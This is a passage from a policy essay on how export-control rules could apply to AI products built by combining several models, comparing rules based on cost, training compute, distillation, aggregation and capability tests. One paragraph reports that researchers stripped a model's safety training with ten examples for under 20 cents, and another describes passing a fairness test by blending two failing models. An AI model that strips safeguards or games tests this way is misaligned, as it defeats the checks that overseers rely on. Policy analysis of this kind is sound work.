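| List the whole by performance | Caught if it reaches the listed score | Caught if it reaches the listed score | Ordinary products that score well | Tests of the finished system |
| "Specially designed" | The coordinator only, if the whole is listed | The coordinator only, if the whole is listed | General-purpose coordinating software | The coordinator's design records |
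| See-through | Not caught | Caught | Products that hardly use the controlled model | Every model in the product |
| De minimis, 25% of cost | Not caught | Not caught, at 8% | Products with a costly but unimportant controlled model | Prices paid |
| De minimis, 25% of training compute | Not caught | Caught, at 60% | Light users of a large controlled model | Training records for all six models |
| De minimis, 25% of running time | Not caught | Depends on the customer | Heavy users with harmless work | Usage logs |
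| Direct product | Only a model that learned from a controlled one | Any of the other five that learned from a controlled one | Models trained on web text that a controlled model wrote | Where training data came from |
| Aggregation by sum | Caught, at 1.2 × 10^26 | Caught, at 2.5 × 10^26 | Large groups of weak models | Training records for all six models |
| Aggregation by largest model | Not caught | Caught | Products that hardly use the largest model | The largest model's training record |
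| Catch-all | Only with evidence of a forbidden use | Only with evidence of a forbidden use | Honest customers whom nervous sellers refuse | The buyer's plans |

### Rules that start from a controlled part

The see-through and de minimis rules both depend on finding a controlled part, and System A doesn't have one. Its controlled share is zero whether officials measure cost, computing or time, so neither better drafting nor a threshold of zero would make these rules cover it.

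The see-through rule does reach System B, as it reached Boeing's airliners. If the integrator ships the six sets of weights to a customer, it ships a controlled item. But if it ships only the coordinator, which calls the controlled model over the internet, no controlled weights leave the country, so the rule would need a clause saying that a call to a hosted model counts. Officials would also need the integrator to say which models it uses, because a customer of a product like the one in the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* may not know which models contributed to an answer.

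Anyone writing a de minimis rule for System B first has to decide what the percentage measures. The controlled model accounts for 8 per cent of the cost, below both American thresholds, but 60 per cent of the operations used to train the six models (1.5 × 10^26 of 2.5 × 10^26). Its share of running time might be 5 per cent for an average customer and 70 per cent for one who mainly sends the hard problems that the coordinator reserves for it.

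Running time is the best guide to how much a customer relies on the controlled model, but nobody knows it until after the sale. Training compute is fixed in advance, but the integrator can easily lower the controlled model's share of it by adding idle models. Adding 18 models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations each, which could be free downloads, would cut that share from 60 per cent to just under 25 without changing how the system works.

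The EU already has a share test based on training compute. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The test is hard to apply when the original developer keeps that figure secret. It also counts only training compute, so System A's integrator, which leaves the weights of all six models unchanged, would have a share of zero.

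A direct product rule could reach part of System A if one of its six models was trained on a controlled model's answers. Developers call this distillation and refer to the two models as the "teacher" and the "student". Pistillo and Villalobos proposed regulating a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold, however little computing the student's own training took. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are more lenient. In the annex, the Commission counts the operations spent generating unpublished training data, including drafts the developer discarded, but not those spent training the teacher.

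Suppose the controlled model in System B uses 10^24 operations to generate private training data for a student model, whose own training takes 1.9 × 10^25. Under the Commission's method, the student's total is 2 × 10^25, so it could join System A as an unregulated model. Under the proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos, it would be regulated from the start.

The stricter rule would be hard to enforce. As Erben and colleagues point out, an auditor can hardly tell whether a dataset contains model-written text, let alone which model wrote it. A developer that collects public web pages will pick up some of that text without knowing it.

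### Rules that start from the whole

The missile regime lists a finished missile by what it can do, and an AI list could treat finished AI systems the same way. It would control any system that reached a stated score on stated tests, regardless of its components. This addresses the worry about System A better than any other rule in the table, because joined models can do some things that none of them can do alone.

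The law would first have to cover systems. Caputo (2025) observes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU's AI Act refers to general-purpose "models", a term that was reasonable when legislators chose it but is a problem now that systems and agents may become the larger source of risk.

The entry would then have to specify how much effort the tester must make. The missile regime defines a drone's range with full tanks, but a composite AI system has no equivalent maximum, because its score can rise with the number of attempts, the tools available and the money spent on each question. A test that allows $10 a question is a poor guide to what a customer could achieve for $1,000, so the entry would need to fix a budget.

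A provider can also pass a test by mixing two models that would each fail it, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) shows. For example, a rule might limit the difference in error rates between two groups of people to five percentage points. One model's error rate is ten points higher for the first group, and another's is ten points higher for the second. If the provider sends half of all requests to each model, the average difference is zero.

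The paper identifies which rules resist this. For a rule based on a threshold, the main condition is quasi-convexity, which means that a blend can never score higher than its highest-scoring member, so two failing models can't pass by being combined. A regulator that tests from outside also sees only a sample of answers, and may pass a system on one sample that it would fail on another.

Once a list names the whole system, "specially designed" can extend the control to its parts. None of the six models would qualify, because their developers made them for general use. Only the coordinator could qualify, and it may be tiny. In *TRINITY* (2025), a compact language model reads the conversation, and a small component added to it picks a model from the pool and assigns it to think, do the work or check the result. Training the coordinator adjusted about 10,000 numbers. Across four tests, the system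 cut errors by an average of 21.9 per cent compared with the next-best method, and it beat every individual model given a comparable budget.

A coordinator this important to the system resembles a missile's guidance set, but it would be harder to control. Its 10,000 numbers fit in a file of about 40 kilobytes, and a competent team could train its own version. A coordinator sold for general use would also escape control under the American definition. The government could instead copy the old encryption rule and control any coordinator that lets users plug in other people's models, but a lot of ordinary software for building AI agents does this too.

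### What the sum of training compute measures

Aggregation covers System A because the sum for its models is 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. A rule that used only the largest single model would not cover it, since that model is at 2 × 10^25, far below the threshold. The six developers should already have the figures needed for the sum.

Erben and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, in which ten models of 10^25 operations each are built into one larger model. They recommend counting only the operations of the largest component model, rather than adding all ten to get 10^26. They concede that a developer could hide computing under this rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, and say that regulators might have to reconsider if that happened. They would not add together the operations of models that stay separate behind a router or a vote.

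The European Commission adds training compute when a developer merges the weights of several models into one. If System A's integrator merged its six models into a single file, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26. If it kept them separate, each would count as 2 × 10^25, even though the total training would be the same.

A plain sum can also count the same training several times. Suppose all six models began as copies of one open model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, and each developer added 2 × 10^24 of its own. Erben and colleagues would count shared training only once for merged models. Applied here, that method gives a total of 3 × 10^25, a quarter of the plain sum. To use this better method, a regulator needs to know which model each one was built from, as well as the training figures.

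The figures are rough because the Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent. An honest report of 1.2 × 10^26 could reflect a true figure anywhere from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold.

The more serious objection is that a system's ability doesn't grow in proportion to the number of models in it. Josef Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often 67 models all failed on the same question. When every model is wrong, no router or vote that picks one of their answers can be right. On one set of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 missed the same 17, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above about 95 per cent.

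Real methods of choosing which model answers each question do much worse than a perfect chooser would. On a hard general test, the best of 15 models scored 85 per cent, and a perfect chooser would have scored 97. On an easier mix of tests, a router that Chen trained to choose scored 90.6 per cent, against 90.1 for the best single model. When Chen asked a language model to choose, it picked the same model every time.

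Majority voting can even score lower than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, and the best single model 90.5 per cent. At least one of the models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models, and models from the same developer, are more likely to make the same errors. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025), by contrast, four models that graded one another's answers beat the strongest of them by about five percentage points. That is a small gain for a pool whose summed compute may be several times that of its best member.

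These results mostly concern systems that choose among finished answers. System A also divides up the work, and the evidence on that is much more varied. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 set-ups with single agents given the same tools and computing. The results ranged from an 80.8 per cent gain on financial problems that split neatly into parts to a 70 per cent loss on planning tasks whose steps had to follow in order.

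The same study found diminishing returns from coordination once a single agent was already good at a task. That limit may depend on the design. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (October 2026) reports that its system kept improving up to 128 agents, while earlier designs levelled off or got worse. Its agents post their findings to a shared store and cite the useful ones, so none of them has to read everything or wait for a particular agent. If all 128 agents ran copies of one model, a rule based on distinct training compute would count that model's compute only once.

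Erben and colleagues argue that a group of models is unlikely to have high-impact capabilities if none of its members does. This seems right for routers and voting systems, since Chen's ceiling applies to them. The argument is less reliable for systems that divide up work and use tools. The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* describes its product as solving tasks that the individual models cannot.

Sakana AI's release page, *Sakana Fugu*, also compares the product's scores with those of Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, which were not in the product's pool of models because the public could not use them. An export control office would want this kind of comparison to learn how close a combination of openly sold models can come to a model that someone has held back. But this one isn't a controlled test, because the other models' scores come from their own developers.

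### What the suppliers know

A catch-all control can apply to System A even if it has no controlled part or test score. But each of the six developers sees a paying customer with ordinary requests, and the integrator may sell to a company that resells to the final user. In the case of Iraq's supergun, officials failed to connect orders placed with two suppliers. System A has six suppliers, and any that offers its model as a free download has no customer record.

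An integrator that hosts the system itself is better placed than a spindle maker, because it can see what customers ask for. The catch-all is therefore most useful against a customer who rents System A and least useful against one who builds it from published models.

### How far the comparison with missiles holds

Controls on missile parts worked best where the parts were scarce, as gyroscopes were for Iraq. Models are not scarce in this way, because anyone with the weights can copy them as often as they like. The buyer can also combine the models after the sale, unseen by customs officers, with a program that may take an afternoon to write.

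Many of the component models are already public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the model-sharing website Hugging Face held more than two million models by 2025, and that free programs can run compressed versions on home computers. Safety training doesn't reliably persist in the copies. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

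Khlaaf and colleagues would respond differently to the lack of distinctive parts, by restricting the use of personal and military data in training. They think existing controls already cover many of an AI system's components, and that its unusual ingredient is the data it learned from. The restriction could help with surveillance and targeting, their main concern, but it would not affect an ability that six models acquired from ordinary text.

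The comparison holds in one respect, since both kinds of assembly take skill. Iraq's clustered space launcher exploded on its only flight, and the mixed results from groups of agents suggest that models are also easy to combine badly. But engineers who learn to combine models well often publish their method, so others can copy it.

### What officials can still count

Supporters of AI controls can answer much of this by pointing out that weights, even if easy to copy, must run on chips, which officials can count, and that most customers use models hosted by a company. According to data cited by Gomes, the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent.

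The reply is strong for a service with millions of users but weak for a single copy. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 17 trillion words or word fragments takes about 2 × 10^25 operations. Stored at one byte per weight, six such models fill 1,200 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so nine chips would hold all six models, and two ordinary servers with eight chips each would leave some working space. The November rule on rented computing starts at about 760 H200s, and the 16 chips needed for a private copy of System A are about 2 per cent of that number.

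Hosted services have records, but someone has to interpret them. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring or restricting models in use and found that 15 rest on technology that major providers already sell. The ratings are worse when a provider stops cooperating, and none of the 20 was adequate against a well-resourced state running the models itself. Checking customers' identities is also harder than it is for training, because a company that trains a large model is a big customer with a long contract, while requests to a finished model arrive in huge numbers, often from other programs. With System A, each host would see only its own part of the work.

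Training figures are no easier to check. According to Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the existing thresholds rely on what developers report, and regulators have no independent technical way to confirm a figure or verify that a company has disclosed all its training runs.

Gomes warns that strict rules could backfire by pushing users away from services that officials can partly inspect. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. It includes chip smuggling and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. Neither shows that the users who worry governments most would have stayed on a monitored service under looser rules.

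### Proposals for closing the gaps

Pistillo and Villalobos made the most detailed attempt to fix thresholds based on training compute. They did not write their proposals for composite systems, and most cover System A only by accident.

| Proposal | Effect on a 2 × 10^25 model in System A |
|---|---|
| Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training | A 20% addition makes 2.4 × 10^25, still below the threshold |
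| Make the threshold ten times lower for a model built by reusing another | Covered if its developer distilled it |
| Cover any student whose teacher is above the threshold | Covered only if it had such a teacher |
| Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25, or even 2 × 10^25, for a model enlarged from a smaller one | Not covered at the first figure, and exactly on the line at the second |
| Count unusually heavy computing during use | Covered if the system calls it often enough |

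The 15 per cent figure comes from published data on how models improve with training. Pistillo and Villalobos calculated that 14.4 per cent more computing lowers a model's prediction error by about 2 per cent, which they treat as the smallest improvement a tester could reliably detect. They argue that anything less is ordinary adaptation.

The last proposal comes closest to dealing with System A, because it counts what a system does after training. By its estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of computing on each request can replace about 100 times as much training. At that rate, a model trained with a fifth of the threshold amount would need roughly 5 to 11 times the normal computing per request to match one trained at the threshold. System A could therefore count as over 10^26 if it called its models a dozen times for each request.

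So could a single model that tried each problem a dozen times, as many ordinary agents do. The proposal would cover System A, but it would also cover much of the software industry. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that officials would struggle to monitor hundreds of smaller models used in this way. They also leave "scaffolding", the software that connects models to tools and to one another, for later research.

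More recent proposals rely less on the threshold. Caputo wants regulators to monitor other inputs, including data and the computing used to run models, and to look for new bottlenecks as the technology changes. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported training compute. This check would also suit composite systems. If a product built from models each trained with 2 × 10^25 operations performed like a single model trained with 10^26, officials would have a reason to investigate it without first deciding whether to add up the training compute of its component models.

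The first objection to all these rules is that they would burden small developers. For fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos reply that training at 10^26 operations costs around $100 million, so only a large organisation could afford to add 15 per cent. That reply doesn't apply to joining models, because training TRINITY's coordinator took between 1,500 and 40,000 trial evaluations, which a small company could pay for. A sum rule would require that company to obtain training records from six developers, some of them abroad and none obliged to help. Pistillo and Villalobos see a similar difficulty with distillation, since a team of six people built one of their examples.

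Companies would also redesign their products. If System A's integrator dropped one model, the sum would be exactly 10^26, which is not "more than" the threshold. The integrator could also sell four models and let each customer connect the other two. System B's integrator could replace the controlled model with a published one. A French satellite maker tried something similar by doing without American parts, but replacing a model would take only days and cost little. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of this kind rewards designs that comply on paper and may put researchers off useful techniques such as merging. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the underlying problem, that most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a single cutoff.

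### A possible draft

These difficulties suggest a two-step rule. Regulators would use summed training compute, counting shared training once, only to decide which systems must be tested. They would then use the test result to decide whether a system needs a licence. If the sum were too high, a company would have to run an unnecessary test, which is much less serious than losing an export.

The integrator should test the system and apply for the license. It chose the models and knows how they fit together, while a developer whose model is one of six may not know that the system exists. Developers would still have to give integrators a training figure for each model and say what it was derived from. To spare small firms, the rule could exempt integrators that run the system on less than a set amount of computing power, perhaps the 12 million TPP in the November rule.

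Under this draft, a large provider of System A would have to test it, because the sum is 1.2 × 10^26. If the system scored below the listed level, the provider could export it freely. If all six models came from the same base, the sum would be 3 × 10^25 and no test would be necessary. System B's integrator would need a licence to ship the controlled weights, however small their share of the cost. If the integrator only called the controlled model over a network, the company hosting that model would have to check who their customers were.

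No agreed test of this kind exists yet for composite systems, and an agency would have to keep replacing the questions as developers trained their models on them. The exemption also covers a group that runs its own copy on 16 chips. Changing the threshold would make little difference to such a group if it used published models, because it would have no supplier to apply for a licence. Officials would need to learn of its plans some other way, and could then use a catch-all control or an is-informed letter to stop whoever was selling it chips or renting it computing power.
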